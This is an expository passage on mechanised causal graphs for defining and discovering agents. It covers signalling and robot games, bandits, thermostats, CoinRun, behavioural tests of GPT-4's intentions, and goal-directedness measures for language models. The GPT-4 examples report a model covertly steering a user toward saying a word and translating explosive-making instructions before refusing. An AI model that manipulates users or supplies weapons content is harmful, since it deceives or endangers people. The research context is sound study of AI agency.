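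Their purpose was to calculate the value of information. Nobody can find out whether smoking has given them cancer before deciding whether to smoke. But a test might measure how susceptible a person's lungs are to tobacco smoke. The result would be evidence about c(s), and including c(s) in the graph lets an analyst work out whether the test is worth its cost. The drawback is that there can be many probabilities to estimate. If the effect has r possible values and its causes have k possible combinations of values, the mechanism node has as many as $r^k$ states.

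This older kind of node resembles X̃ but is not the same. In each run, the equivalent node for the mouse would take one of four states, in which the ice carries the mouse the way it chose, the opposite way, left whatever it chose, or right whatever it chose. If only the first two states are possible, p is the probability of the first, so it describes the node's distribution over many runs. Heckerman and Shachter note that Pearl calls c(s) a disturbance, which makes it the counterpart of the random inputs in a structural causal model.

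The sequel, *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality* (Heckerman and Shachter, 2013), dates from 1995 and already connects mechanisms with one another. In one example, a doctor recommends a treatment, the patient takes it or doesn't, and the patient recovers or doesn't. One mechanism describes how the patient reacts to recommendations, as a complier, defier, always taker or never taker. Another describes how the treatment affects the patient, who may be helped, hurt, always cured or never cured. A single gene could influence both mechanisms, so knowing that a patient is a defier would be evidence about whether the treatment would help. Unlike Pearl's theory, Heckerman and Shachter's did not require disturbances to be independent of one another.

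In a companion paper, *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Causal Networks* (2013), Heckerman calls the assumption that there are no such connections "mechanism independence". He uses it to adapt methods for learning networks from data, but acknowledges that dependent mechanisms can't be ruled out in general. In one of his examples, a car normally moves when it starts. If a parking attendant has put a restraint on a tyre, the mechanism linking starting to moving is in a different state, and the car stays put whether it starts or not.

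The idea that mechanisms can depend on one another therefore predates 2022. But these papers have no mechanism for the decision. The decision maker picks an option, and Heckerman and Shachter prove that a causal mechanism, as they define it, doesn't respond to the decisions. Their graphs have no node for a decision rule, so they can't show a rule responding to a change in the world.

Philip Dawid came closer in 2002 with graphs in which every object-level variable has a parameter variable that fixes its distribution. Kenton and colleagues say he acknowledged that the parameters might be linked but did not consider those links, and Hammond and colleagues likewise say he drew the diagram without investigating dependencies between mechanisms. In 2020 Juan Correa and Elias Bareinboim used regime indicators, which roughly correspond to mechanism variables, in a calculus for working out the effects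 of soft interventions from observational data.

The new step was to draw causal arrows into the mechanisms of decisions and to interpret them as adaptation. This contradicts the assumption of independent mechanisms, which is common in causal machine learning. Under that assumption, changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged, and knowing one provides no information about the others. This is plausible for temperature and altitude, because the physical relationship between them is the same in every country, even though some countries are higher than others. It fails for the mouse, whose decision rule changes when the ice does and is therefore evidence about the ice. Kenton and colleagues conclude that methods relying on independent mechanisms suit only systems without agents, and they name sociological data as a case where these methods are likely unsuitable.

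The two recent frameworks differ in which arrows they allow between mechanisms. Hammond and colleagues start from a game whose decisions are already labeled, and allow arrows only into decision rules. Kenton and colleagues start without labels, so they allow an arrow between any two mechanisms, and their fourth assumption excludes only terminal edges into mechanisms that don't belong to decisions. Their graphs include an arrow for the brine that runs from one patch of ice to another, which Hammond and colleagues' graphs would have to omit.

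## A worker and an employer: which mechanisms matter to which decision

Two mice competing for the same cheese would each have to adapt to the other's decision rule. Hammond and colleagues work through such a case in detail, using a version of Michael Spence's 1973 job-market game.

A worker is either hard-working or lazy, and she knows which. She chooses whether to go to university and then applies for a job. The employer wants hard workers, but its automated hiring system sees only whether an applicant has a degree. Let T be the worker's type, S her choice about studying, H the employer's choice about hiring, and $U_W$ and $U_E$ the utilities of the worker and the employer. The payoffs are as follows, with the worker's first:

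| Worker | Employer hires | Employer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-working, no degree | 5, 3 | 0, −1 |
| Hard-working, degree | 4, 3 | −1, −1 |
| Lazy, no degree | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |
| Lazy, degree | 3, −2 | −2, 0 |

Getting a degree lowers a hard-working worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2. The degree adds nothing to the employer's payoff, so the employer cares about it only as evidence of the worker's type. If a worker is hard-working with probability μ, the employer's expected payoff is 5μ − 2 from hiring and −μ from rejecting. The employer should therefore hire whenever μ is above one third.

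In the object-level diagram, arrows run from T, S and H into $U_W$, and from T and H into $U_E$. The information links are T → S and S → H. There is no link from T to H because the employer can't see the worker's type.

Hammond and colleagues turn this diagram into a mechanised game by giving each of its five variables a mechanism. T̃ is the share p of workers who are hard-working, $\tilde U_W$ and $\tilde U_E$ are the payoff functions, and S̃ and H̃ are the two decision rules. They assume that both agents know the share and the payoffs. Arrows between mechanisms can point only into S̃ and H̃, which leaves eight possible arrows.

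### A test for relevance

Koller and Milch devised a test called s-reachability to find out which decision rules matter to which others. Hammond and colleagues extend it to the mechanisms of all variables. To test whether the mechanism of a variable V can matter to the rule for a decision D:

1. Take the object-level diagram and give V one new parent, Ṽ.
2. Pick out the utilities that belong to D's agent and lie downstream of D.
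3. Check whether D and its observations together d-separate Ṽ from those utilities. If they don't, draw an arrow from Ṽ to D̃.

The test works because an agent that knows its observations needs only to compare how each decision would affect its utilities. For this it needs the probabilities Pr(u | d, pa), where u is the downstream utilities, d is the decision and pa is the observations. A mechanism matters if changing it can change these probabilities, and d-separation shows whether it can.

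The test for the employer is whether any path to $U_E$ is open with H and S held fixed. For the worker, it is whether any path to $U_W$ is open with S and T held fixed.

| Mechanism | Matters to the employer's rule H̃? | Matters to the worker's rule S̃? |
|---|---|---|
| T̃ (share of hard workers) | Yes, by T̃ → T → $U_E$ | No, she already knows T |
| S̃ (worker's rule) | Yes, by S̃ → S ← T → $U_E$ | – |
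| H̃ (employer's rule) | – | Yes, by H̃ → H → $U_W$ |
| $\tilde U_W$ (worker's payoffs) | No | Yes, directly |
| $\tilde U_E$ (employer's payoffs) | Yes, directly | No |

The path from S̃ to $U_E$ is open because S is a collider and the employer observes it. The employer can't judge what a degree is evidence of without knowing who chooses to study. The employer can conclude that an applicant with a degree is hard-working if only hard-working types study, but can conclude nothing from the degree if everyone does.

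The share of hard workers matters to the employer for a similar reason, since any estimate of an applicant's type starts from it. The worker doesn't need to make this estimate. Suppose the employer hires only graduates. A hard-working type then gets 4 by studying, a lazy type gets 3, and either gets 0 by not studying. Both types therefore study, whether half of all workers are hard-working or only a quarter.

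But if the share of hard workers falls from a half to a quarter and the employer knows it, the employer is better off not hiring these graduates, because a quarter is below the threshold of one third. Studying is then a waste of effort for the worker. So the share of hard workers affects the worker's rule, but only through the employer's rule, along the path T̃ → H̃ → S̃. The same is true of the employer's payoffs, which affect the worker's rule only through the employer's.

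An arrow means only that the mechanism matters for some choice of numbers, as with the criteria for incentives. If every worker were hard-working, the employer would hire every applicant and could ignore the worker's rule, but the arrow from S̃ to H̃ would still be in the graph.

### The loop between the two rules

The worker's rule depends on the employer's and the employer's on the worker's, so the mechanised graph contains a loop. Nobody can work out one rule first and then the other. The solution has to be a pair of rules in which each is a best response to the other, which is a Nash equilibrium. With half of all workers hard-working, Hammond and colleagues find three kinds:

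- **Nobody studies.** The lack of a degree tells the employer nothing. Half of the applicants are hard-working, so it hires them all, and a worker who is sure of a job has no use for a degree. Her expected payoff is 5.
- **Some hard-working types study.** Lazy types never study, and hard-working types study half of the time. The employer hires every graduate. Exactly one third of the others are hard-working, so it is indifferent about them and hires them with probability 4/5. A hard-working type then gets 4 with or without a degree, which is why she is willing to randomise. The worker's expected payoff is 4.
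- **Everyone studies.** The employer hires graduates, and would hire an applicant without a degree with probability at most 3/5. A lazy type gets 3 by studying and could get no more than 3 otherwise. The worker's expected payoff, averaged over the two types, is 3.5.

The employer's expected payoff is 0.5 in all three equilibria, so the studying benefits nobody. Workers in the third equilibrium study anyway, because no single worker can gain by stopping while the employer's rule stays the same. The types, the payoffs and the share of hard workers are the same in all three. The equilibria differ only in the worker's rule and the employer's rule, each of which is optimal given the other.

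The loop explains only some of the variety in equilibria. When nobody studies, the employer never meets a graduate, so its rule for graduates doesn't affect its payoff. It may hire them with any probability q from 0 to 1, and each value of q gives a different equilibrium. Kenton and colleagues require a single solution, which would exclude this game.

Some games have no equilibrium if agents must randomise separately at each decision. However, an equilibrium always exists if no agent's own decision rules form a loop under s-reachability. The worker and the employer make one decision each, so their game meets this condition.

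### Replacing best response with another principle

To say how agents choose their rules, Hammond and colleagues attach a rationality relation to each decision. The relation pairs every setting of the other mechanisms with the decision rules that the agent might adopt in response. It must always allow at least one rule and can allow several, since an agent may be indifferent between them. For best response, the relation is

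$$\pi_D \in r_D(\mathrm{pa}_{\tilde D}) \iff \pi_D \in \arg\max_{\hat\pi_D}\; \mathbb{E}_{(\hat\pi_D,\,\pi_{-D})}[U]$$

where $\pi_{-D}$ stands for all the other decision rules and U for the sum of the agent's utilities. A rational outcome of the game is a set of rules that satisfies every relation at once. If each agent has one decision and the principle is best response, the rational outcomes are the Nash equilibria.

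A different principle can change both the outcomes and the arrows. If the employer hires by tossing a fair coin, regardless of what it knows, H̃ has no incoming arrows and the loop disappears. The worker gets 2.5 on average if she doesn't study and less if she does, so she never studies. The relations can also describe agents who accept any rule within ε of the best. If the employer hired everyone, a worker who planned to study only if hard-working would expect 4.5 out of a possible 5. With ε = 0.5, her plan would be acceptable, though not a best response.

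Even best response gives a slightly different graph from the one above. A best response maximises overall expected utility, which weights each situation by its probability. If every worker is hard-working, the plan for what to do if lazy doesn't affect expected utility, so a foolish plan is as much a best response as a sensible one. If half are lazy, the foolish plan is no longer a best response. The set of best responses therefore depends on the share of hard workers, so the arrow T̃ → S̃ has to be added back.

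S-reachability leaves this arrow out because the criterion belongs to a stricter principle, which Hammond and colleagues identify with subgame perfection and which roughly requires agents to choose well even in situations that never come up. The general method is to find the smallest set of probabilities that settles an agent's choice under a given principle, then check which mechanisms can alter those probabilities. Subgame perfection requires only Pr(u | d, pa), while best response also requires Pr(pa), the probability of each situation, so the best-response graph has an extra arrow wherever a mechanism can affect what the agent observes.

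The choice of principle makes more difference in their example of two warehouse robots. The first robot fetches orders, either quickly, at the risk of breaking things, or slowly. The second sees which it does and decides whether to patrol. By patrolling it can repair breakages, but it may get in the first robot's way. These are the expected payoffs, with the first robot's given first:

| First robot | Second robot patrols | Second robot stays put |
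|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| Slow | 1, 5 | 2, 6 |

In one Nash equilibrium, the second robot patrols whatever happens and the first is quick, since slowing down would lower its payoff from 2 to 1. But if the first robot did slow down, the second would get 5 by patrolling when it could get 6 by not patrolling. Game theorists call the second robot's policy of patrolling anyway a non-credible threat. Best response allows this threat because the first robot never slows down, so the second never has to carry it out.

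Under subgame perfection, the second robot patrols only when the first is quick. The first then gets 2 at either speed, so both speeds remain possible. A third principle, trembling-hand perfection, requires rules to remain optimal when agents occasionally make mistakes. This leaves only the quick speed, because being quick yields slightly more than 2 if the second robot sometimes forgets to patrol after a quick run, and being slow yields slightly less than 2 if it sometimes patrols after a slow one.

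Under best response, each robot's rule depends on the other's, so the arrows between the rules form a loop. Subgame perfection removes the arrow from the first robot's rule to the second's, because the second robot sees what the first has done and doesn't need to know the rule that produced it. An analyst can then solve for the second robot's rule and use the result to find the first robot's rule.

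### One question asked twice

Suppose a government sends the worker to university whatever her type. How well off is she?

If the employer doesn't know, this is an object-level intervention on S, and the employer keeps the rule it already had. In the equilibria where some or all workers study, it hires every graduate, and the worker gets 5 minus an average studying cost of 1.5, which is 3.5. In the equilibria where nobody studies, it hires graduates with probability q, and the worker gets 5q − 1.5. That can be anything from −1.5 to 3.5. (Hammond and colleagues list only the two ends of this range.)

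If the employer does know, the government has intervened on the mechanism S̃, fixing the worker's rule at "always study" before the employer chooses its own. Every applicant now has a degree and half are hard-working, so the employer hires them all, and the only possible answer is 3.5. The low payoffs in the first version arose because the employer's treatment of graduates had never affected its own payoff before.

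The query about the unknown intervention has many answers because the game has many equilibria and the model doesn't select one. Hammond and colleagues therefore define the answer to a causal query as a set, with a value for each rational outcome, so anyone describing the effect has to specify which outcomes they mean. Being sent to university without the employer's knowledge lowers the worker's payoff from 5 to at most 3.5 if nobody was studying before, and from 4 to 3.5 if some were. It makes no difference if everyone was. The intervention therefore never helps her, and harms her only in some equilibria. An analyst who wants a single number has to add something to the game, such as a probability for each equilibrium.

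If we observe only that a worker has studied, we can rule out the equilibria where no worker studies, so her expected payoff is either 4 or 3.5. If we also learn that her rule is always to study, her expected payoff must be 3.5.

Observing a rule also differs from imposing one. Suppose a lottery sends half of all workers to university regardless of type. No equilibrium contains this rule, so if we condition on observing a worker follow it, there are no equilibria in which to compute her payoff. But a government could impose the lottery and announce it. A degree would then carry no information about a worker's type, the employer would hire everyone, and the worker would get 5 − 0.75 = 4.25 on average.

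The answer to a counterfactual question also depends on the equilibrium. One such question is what a worker who didn't study would have got if she had, with the employer's rule unchanged. In the equilibrium where some hard-working types study, a worker without a degree has a one-third chance of being hard-working. Studying would have cost her 5/3 on average, so her expected payoff would have been about 3.33. If nobody studies, the lack of a degree is no evidence of her type, and the answer is again 5q − 1.5. Hammond and colleagues give 3.5 as the only answer, but by their own definition that holds only when nobody studies and q = 1.

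If the counterfactual changes a mechanism, we also have to decide which equilibrium the agents would have played. Hammond and colleagues usually recompute every rule. They also describe an alternative that keeps as many of the actual rules as possible, which makes more use of what we observed but takes more work when rules depend on each other in a loop. If a rule involves chance, we must also specify which random draws carry over to the counterfactual. Hammond and colleagues treat an agent's draws as independent across situations and across rules, but acknowledge that other choices could give different answers.

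### When only some agents know

In both versions of the university question, the answer depended only on whether the employer knew about the change. With more agents and more changes, different agents may know about different changes. For example, the employer may not know that a worker has a second job offer, while the worker may not know that the employer has a hiring quota. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the theory to cases like this.

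They start from four basic operations on a mechanised game:

- fix an object-level variable, either at one value or by giving it a new distribution;
- fix a mechanism variable, which for a decision rule can mean replacing its rationality relation;
- add an object-level variable;
- remove an object-level variable.

They prove that each operation is a valid causal intervention and that every causal intervention breaks down into a series of these operations. The second result is easier to prove than it sounds, because the series can simply add all the variables of the new game, remove all those of the old one and attach new rationality relations. In practice, an analyst would look for a shorter series.

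Their second theorem concerns which agents know about which operations. The operations can always be arranged in successive batches so that, for each agent, the game at some stage is exactly the one that agent knows about. A batch can undo earlier changes as well as make new ones. To answer a query, the analyst finds an equilibrium at each stage, fixes the rules of the agents who will see no later changes, and applies the next batch. The extreme cases are an agent that sees every change and an agent that sees none, which correspond respectively to Hammond and colleagues' pre-policy and post-policy interventions. The procedure picks one equilibrium at random at each stage, so a single run doesn't provide the full set of answers. It is also generally too slow for large games.

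Mishra and colleagues apply this to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Alice and Bob each serve one year if both cooperate and two if both defect. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other serves five years. Someone tells Alice, but not Bob, that they will both go free if they both cooperate. In the game as Alice understands it, mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium alongside mutual defection. Bob still defects. If Alice chooses between her two options by tossing a coin, they serve an average of 4.5 years in total, up from 4 when both defect. Whether the promise is true makes no difference, since they never both cooperate.

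This result requires Alice to assume that Bob has heard the same news. If she knew that he hadn't, she would expect him to defect and would do the same. The method therefore represents which changes an agent knows about, but not what the agent believes others know.

Interventions that agents know about can also remove arrows between mechanisms. Under s-reachability, the worker's rule matters to the employer through the route S̃ → S ← T → $U_E$. Best response adds the route S̃ → S, because the rule affects how often the employer sees a degree. Setting S to "study" for everyone cuts every arrow into S, which breaks both routes. The employer then no longer needs to consider how workers choose, so the loop disappears.

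Deleting the link S → H, which hides degrees from the employer, also breaks the loop. If half of all workers are hard-working, the employer then hires everyone and nobody studies. This is the game's only outcome, instead of the earlier three kinds of equilibrium, and it is the one the worker likes best.

Mishra and colleagues also use mechanism interventions to represent commitment, where one agent fixes its rule in advance in order to influence another. In their example, a leader chooses top or bottom and a follower chooses left or right, with the leader's payoff given first:

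| Leader | Follower goes left | Follower goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Top is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so without commitment the leader plays top, the follower goes left, and the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to bottom and the follower knows, the follower goes right and the leader gets 3. Committing to a fair coin toss between top and bottom raises the leader's expected payoff to 3.5. The best commitment is to play top two thirds of the time, which makes the follower indifferent and gives the leader about 3.67 if the follower goes right.

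All of this depends on the follower knowing about the commitment. If the leader commits to bottom in secret, the follower goes left as before and the leader gets 1. (Mishra and colleagues give 2 for this case, but that is the payoff for top and left.)

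## A bandit, a thermostat and a language model: where the line between the levels falls

In the examples so far, the ice, the payoffs and the worker's rule are mechanism variables because the modeller put them in the second layer when describing the game. A real system doesn't come already divided into layers. The odds of a slot machine, the wiring of a heater and the weights of a neural network are physical facts, and so are the coins that drop out, the temperature of the room and the text on the screen. Anyone who draws a two-layer graph of such a system has to decide which facts go in which layer.

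### Two rounds of a bandit

In an appendix, Kenton and colleagues work through the example of a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, with unknown rewards. X is the arm the program pulls and U is the reward. The appendix has no numbers, so suppose there are two arms. Arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, and arm B does so with probability 0.3. Otherwise the reward is 0. The program tosses a fair coin to pick its first arm. After that, it pulls the same arm again if the last reward was 1 and switches arms if it was 0.

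The derivation has four steps, with subscripts marking the round:

1. Draw two rounds. Each has an arrow from the arm to the reward, $X_1 → U_1$ and $X_2 → U_2$.
2. Give each of the four variables a mechanism. $\tilde U_1$ and $\tilde U_2$ are the odds in the two rounds, and $\tilde X_1$ and $\tilde X_2$ are the program's rules for choosing. The second rule depends on what happened in the first round, so arrows run from $X_1$ and $U_1$ into $\tilde X_2$.
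3. Marginalise the first round. This means dropping $X_1$ and $U_1$ from the graph and averaging over the values they might have taken. The route $\tilde U_1 → U_1 → \tilde X_2$ becomes a direct arrow, $\tilde U_1 → \tilde X_2$.
4. Merge the copies, so that there is one node Ũ for the odds and one node X̃ for the rule. Setting a merged node means setting both copies, while observing X̃ means observing only the second.

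With the numbers above, the program chooses A in the second round if it began with A and won, or began with B and lost. The probability of this is

$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.75$$

If someone swaps the odds of the two arms, the probability falls to 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.25. The rule therefore responds to the odds, as the arrow from Ũ to X̃ shows.

The arrow is terminal. The reward has no effects to cut, and if both arms pay equally often, the program ends up on A half the time however often that is. The labelling procedure therefore returns X as a decision and U as a utility. (Step 3 also produces an arrow from $\tilde X_1$ to $\tilde X_2$, because the first rule affects which arm the program tries first. Merging would turn this into an arrow from X̃ to itself, which the models don't allow, so it disappears.)

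Step 4 treats setting and observing differently so that the program has time to learn. If someone changed the odds only in the second round, the program would pick its arm before it received any evidence of the change. The drawback is that a merged node is not quite an ordinary variable, since setting it involves both rounds and observing it involves only one.

Two rounds also leave little time for learning. The best rule is always to pull A, but even in the long run this program would pull A only about 78 per cent of the time. It adapts to the odds, but it doesn't meet the correctness theorem's assumption of optimal choice.

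The graph after step 2 still has arrows from object-level variables into a mechanism, so it is not yet a mechanised model. The discovery procedure treats such arrows as an error. Marginalising the first round removes them. Agents can therefore learn from experience without violating the rule against these arrows, as long as the experience took place in earlier rounds that the graph leaves out.

### What lasts from one round to the next

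The derivation suggests that, in general, mechanisms persist across rounds, while each object-level variable belongs to a single round. The odds stay the same from pull to pull, and so does the program's rule once its learning has settled, but each pull has its own choice of arm and its own reward. A modeller who has listed the object-level variables of a repeated situation doesn't need to list the mechanisms separately, because they are whatever stays the same while those variables take new values.

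Whether a fact is an object-level variable or a mechanism then depends on how long a round lasts. Suppose somebody puts the mouse in its box once a night, and only some nights have frost. Tonight's frost is an object-level variable, and the frequency of frost is its mechanism. If there are a hundred rounds in one night, the frost is the same in all of them and belongs with the mechanisms.

Critics object that people can change their policy in the middle of a round. A driver who hears on the radio that a bridge has closed picks another route at once, and other drivers may plan on her doing so. This looks like an arrow from an object-level event to a decision rule within one round. One response is to use shorter rounds, so that the news arrives in one round and her new rule applies in the next. Another is to say that she had the same rule all along, which mapped radio reports to routes, and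 that the news was an observation the rule already covered.

### Thermostats and frozen policies

A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heater on when the room is colder than that. If someone rewires the heater to cool the room, the thermostat still turns it on at 18 degrees, the room gets colder, and the heater stays on. The thermostat still responds to the temperature, but its rule stays the same when the heater's effect changes, so it is not an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition.

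Designers who knew about the new wiring would probably have built a thermostat that switched on when the room was too warm. The thermostat together with its design process adapts, so the larger system is an agent. The thermostat alone follows the same rule in every round, where a round is one reading and one setting of the switch. A round of the design process is one product, and the rule can change between products.

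The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards over many trials. Training adjusts the program's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to each input. The weights stay fixed after training, so a learned policy that goes right for cheese will usually keep going right after the cheese moves to the left, but a new round of training would produce a policy that goes left. Kenton and colleagues therefore treat the training process as an agent, but generally not the learned policy. In their view, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

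*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses a real case from the video game CoinRun, in which a character has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. A program trained only on levels with the coin at the far right learned to run to the end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the character, the program still ran to the end. A program trained with coins in many places went to the coin wherever it was. The coin's position in training affected what each program learned, but the first program's frozen policy did not respond to the coin's new position.

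The second program is harder to classify. Its weights are also fixed, but its movements change when the coin moves because it can see the coin. Moving the coin in one run only gives the program a different observation, and a single rule, "go to the coin", covers every case. A better test of adaptation would be to reverse the game's controls and see whether the program learned to press the opposite buttons.

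Including the creation process greatly broadens the notion of an agent. A spinal reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so the reflex together with evolution adapts in the same sense as a thermostat together with its designers. Including the creation process also distinguishes between physically identical objects. Suppose two identical rocks block identical pipes, but one rolled there and the other was cut to fit by a mason who measured the pipe. If the pipes had been wider, the mason would have cut a larger rock, so the mason's rock together with its history passes the test, while the rock that rolled there fails.

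Whether to count a finished object and its past as one system depends on the question. The thermostat alone is the right system for predicting what happens after someone rewires the heater this afternoon, since its designers won't be there to correct it. But explaining why thermostats turn heaters on in cold rooms requires including the designers.

### Labels depend on what the model includes

Including or leaving out the designers changes the labels, and so do other choices of variables. In the earlier example of a blueprint B, a thermometer T and the correctness C of its readings, the thermometer's label changed when the modeller left out one of the other two variables. This happened because of what T̃ stands for.

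With the blueprint in the model, T̃ is the workshop's way of turning a blueprint into a thermometer. If the standard scale changes from Celsius to Fahrenheit, the designer's rule, B̃, changes, but the workshop follows blueprints as before. Without the blueprint, T̃ is the overall distribution of thermometers the workshop produces. That distribution changes with the scale because it includes the designer's response, so the arrow from C̃ leads to T̃ and the procedure labels the thermometer a decision.

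If the model includes the blueprint but not correctness, the designer still responds to changes in how the workshop reads blueprints. T has no effects in this model, so the arrow from T̃ to B̃ is terminal and the thermometer becomes a utility. The three graphs are consistent because T̃ in the second graph is a different quantity from T̃ in the others. Leaving out the blueprint is the same as leaving out the first round of the bandit, in that another variable's mechanism then includes the response.

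Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, generalise the point. They start from a definition of agency with four conditions and argue that an observer has to choose something before judging whether a system meets any of them. They call the four choices together a reference frame. All four arise for the thermostat:

| Condition | What the observer chooses | A question about the thermostat |
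|---|---|---|
| It is a separate individual | A boundary | Are its designers part of the system? |
| It is the source of its actions | A set of causal variables | Does the model include its blueprint? |
| It has a goal | A way to tell real goals from trivial ones | Does a broken one that always sets 20 degrees aim at 20 degrees? |
| It adapts | Which changes in behaviour count | Is turning on in the cold adaptation, or a fixed rule at work? |

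The second row builds on Kenton and colleagues, who described their labels as relative to a frame. The last row applies to the second CoinRun program. An observer who counts any change in output as adaptation will say the program adapts, but one who looks for a change in the mapping from inputs to outputs will say it doesn't.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of frames and a proof for later work. They also suggest that there might be principles for choosing frames, such as preferring the one that predicts best. Kenton and colleagues say that a variable's values should cover every possibility without overlapping, and that no variable's value should logically rule out a value of another. Once the variables are chosen, the results of experiments don't depend on the observer. For example,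 a wall thermostat won't change its switching temperature because someone has rewired the heater, whichever frame we choose.

### Fixed weights and changing prompts

A language model is a neural network that continues a text. Its weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so by the reasoning above it looks like a frozen policy. But its input, the prompt, can describe a change in the world. If we put the model in the mouse's position and tell it that the ice now usually carries it the wrong way, it may well choose left. Researchers call this adjustment in-context learning.

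As with the driver, the repeated-rounds reading allows two descriptions of this case. If a round is a whole conversation, the prompt is an observation, the decision rule is the fixed mapping from prompts to replies, and nothing has adapted. If a round is a single move within a conversation, information from earlier moves persists and changes how the model chooses from then on. The decision rule for a move then responds to the described change in the ice, and a mechanism arrow represents that response. The second description treats the model and its accumulated text as one system, much as the wider view of the thermostat includes its designers.

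Ward and colleagues change the prompt to study what a language model intends. They say an agent intends an outcome if it would no longer need its chosen action if that outcome were certain to happen anyway. For example, Alice intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because she wouldn't bother if they were sure to grow without her. If her watering also muddies the path, the mud is a side effect, because she would still water the plants if the path were going to be muddy anyway.

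To test for intentions from behaviour alone, they represent an agent as a policy oracle Γ, a function that takes an intervention on the environment and returns the policy the agent would then adopt. This plays the part of the equation for a decision rule in a mechanised graph. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the original environment, π is the agent's policy there, and $\mathcal{M}_{Y_\pi}$ is the same environment with the outcome Y fixed at the value that π would produce, the agent behaviourally intends that outcome, roughly, when

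$$\Gamma(\mathcal{M}) \neq \Gamma(\mathcal{M}_{Y_\pi})$$

Under the full definition, the experimenter can also fix several outcomes together, or fix them only in some circumstances, as long as nothing in the set is unnecessary.

This test is at the mechanism level because the agent has to know about the guarantee. If somebody secretly arranged for the plants to grow on one particular day, Alice would water them as usual. Ward and colleagues prove that the test agrees with a definition based on the agent's own beliefs and utility if the agent chooses optimally under every intervention and keeps its original policy only when that is strictly better. If Alice keeps watering out of habit after it has become pointless, the test fails to detect her intention.

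They then apply the test to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, in eight short conversations:

- A user who may be having a heart attack asks whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 urges the user to call for help and not to self-treat. When the user adds that an ambulance is on its way, GPT-4 recommends the aspirin, provided the user isn't allergic. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that it intended the user to get medical help.
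- The system prompt, an instruction that comes before the conversation, tells GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". When the user asks about breakfast, GPT-4 hints at a long yellow fruit. If the user suggests a banana unprompted, it simply agrees. If the user suggests an apple, it goes on hinting.
- The instruction adds that the user will say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 steers the user towards "monkey" first and moves on to "banana" once the user has said it.
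- A user asks for an English translation of French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, and GPT-4 provides it. When the user adds that they already know how to make C-4, it refuses.

These demonstrations consist of one conversation for each condition and give no success rates. Ward and colleagues count a policy as changed if the replies differ in meaning, which leaves room for judgement. For example, the reply to the apple also differs from the first reply, but it counts as the same policy only because it is still aimed at getting a banana. The conversations show that GPT-4's replies can depend on what the prompt implies about consequences, but not whether GPT-4 would adapt to an unannounced change in those consequences, as the bandit does after a few losses.

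The translation case shows how an edit to a prompt can do more than fix an outcome. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised the French text as instructions for C-4 until the user named the substance in English. Or it may have recognised them from the start, and the added sentence may have changed how it weighed being helpful against being harmless. The edit changed how GPT-4 interpreted the situation on the first explanation, and which goal prevailed on the second.

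Behaviour alone often can't separate an agent's goal from its beliefs. A mouse that goes left when the cheese is probably on the right may want the cheese and believe that the ice will carry it the opposite way, or it may want to avoid the cheese and believe that the ice will carry it where it chose to go. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, states the general result that nobody can recover both an agent's goal and its model of the world from its behaviour without further assumptions.

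The survey describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about agents with known utilities in causal influence diagrams with binary variables. If such an agent does nearly as well as possible under a whole family of interventions, an algorithm can approximately recover its causal model from its policies. The theorem assumes unlimited, exact queries, and it doesn't establish that the agent stores this model in any particular form. Kenton and colleagues can identify utilities without knowing them in advance because they assume instead that the agent responds correctly to the world as it really is.

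### How fully models pursue a goal

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, ran a larger experiment on a related question. They wanted to know how far a model uses the abilities it has in pursuit of the goal it has been given. Their measure compares its actual performance with what it could achieve if it used those abilities fully:

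$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{r - r_0}{r_c - r_0}$$

Here $r$ is the model's average return on the task, $r_0$ is the average return from choosing at random, and $r_c$ is the best average return that any policy at the model's level of ability could achieve. Suppose random choices would produce towers averaging 15 centimetres, full use of the model's abilities would produce towers averaging 17, and the model's actual towers average 16.5. Its score is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75. A weak model that uses its full abilities can therefore score higher than a strong model that uses only part of its abilities.

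The tasks involve building towers from three, four or five simulated blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and each measurement has random error with a standard deviation of a tenth of the block's height. There are four main tasks:

- Build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring the blocks as often as one likes.
- Divide blocks of known heights into two towers that are as equal as possible, and state the answer.
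- Build those towers as well, with a 20 per cent chance that an action goes astray and a 20 per cent chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia.
- Do the same without being told the heights.

To estimate a model's abilities, the researchers tested it separately on each part of a task. For the first task, they asked it only to estimate a block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 cases in which a builder made errors of the same size and always stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest. They ran eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic with 30 random seeds on each task.

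No model was fully goal-directed on the tasks that involved measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the results can't rule out that they reached the maximum on those tasks. Every model took significantly fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but did not take any. Longer texts did not explain the decline. The ranking of the models was roughly the same across tasks.

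On the first task, telling Gemini 2.0 Flash in its system prompt to "really go for it" improved its performance, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made its performance worse. Even with the encouragement, it performed far below what its abilities allowed.

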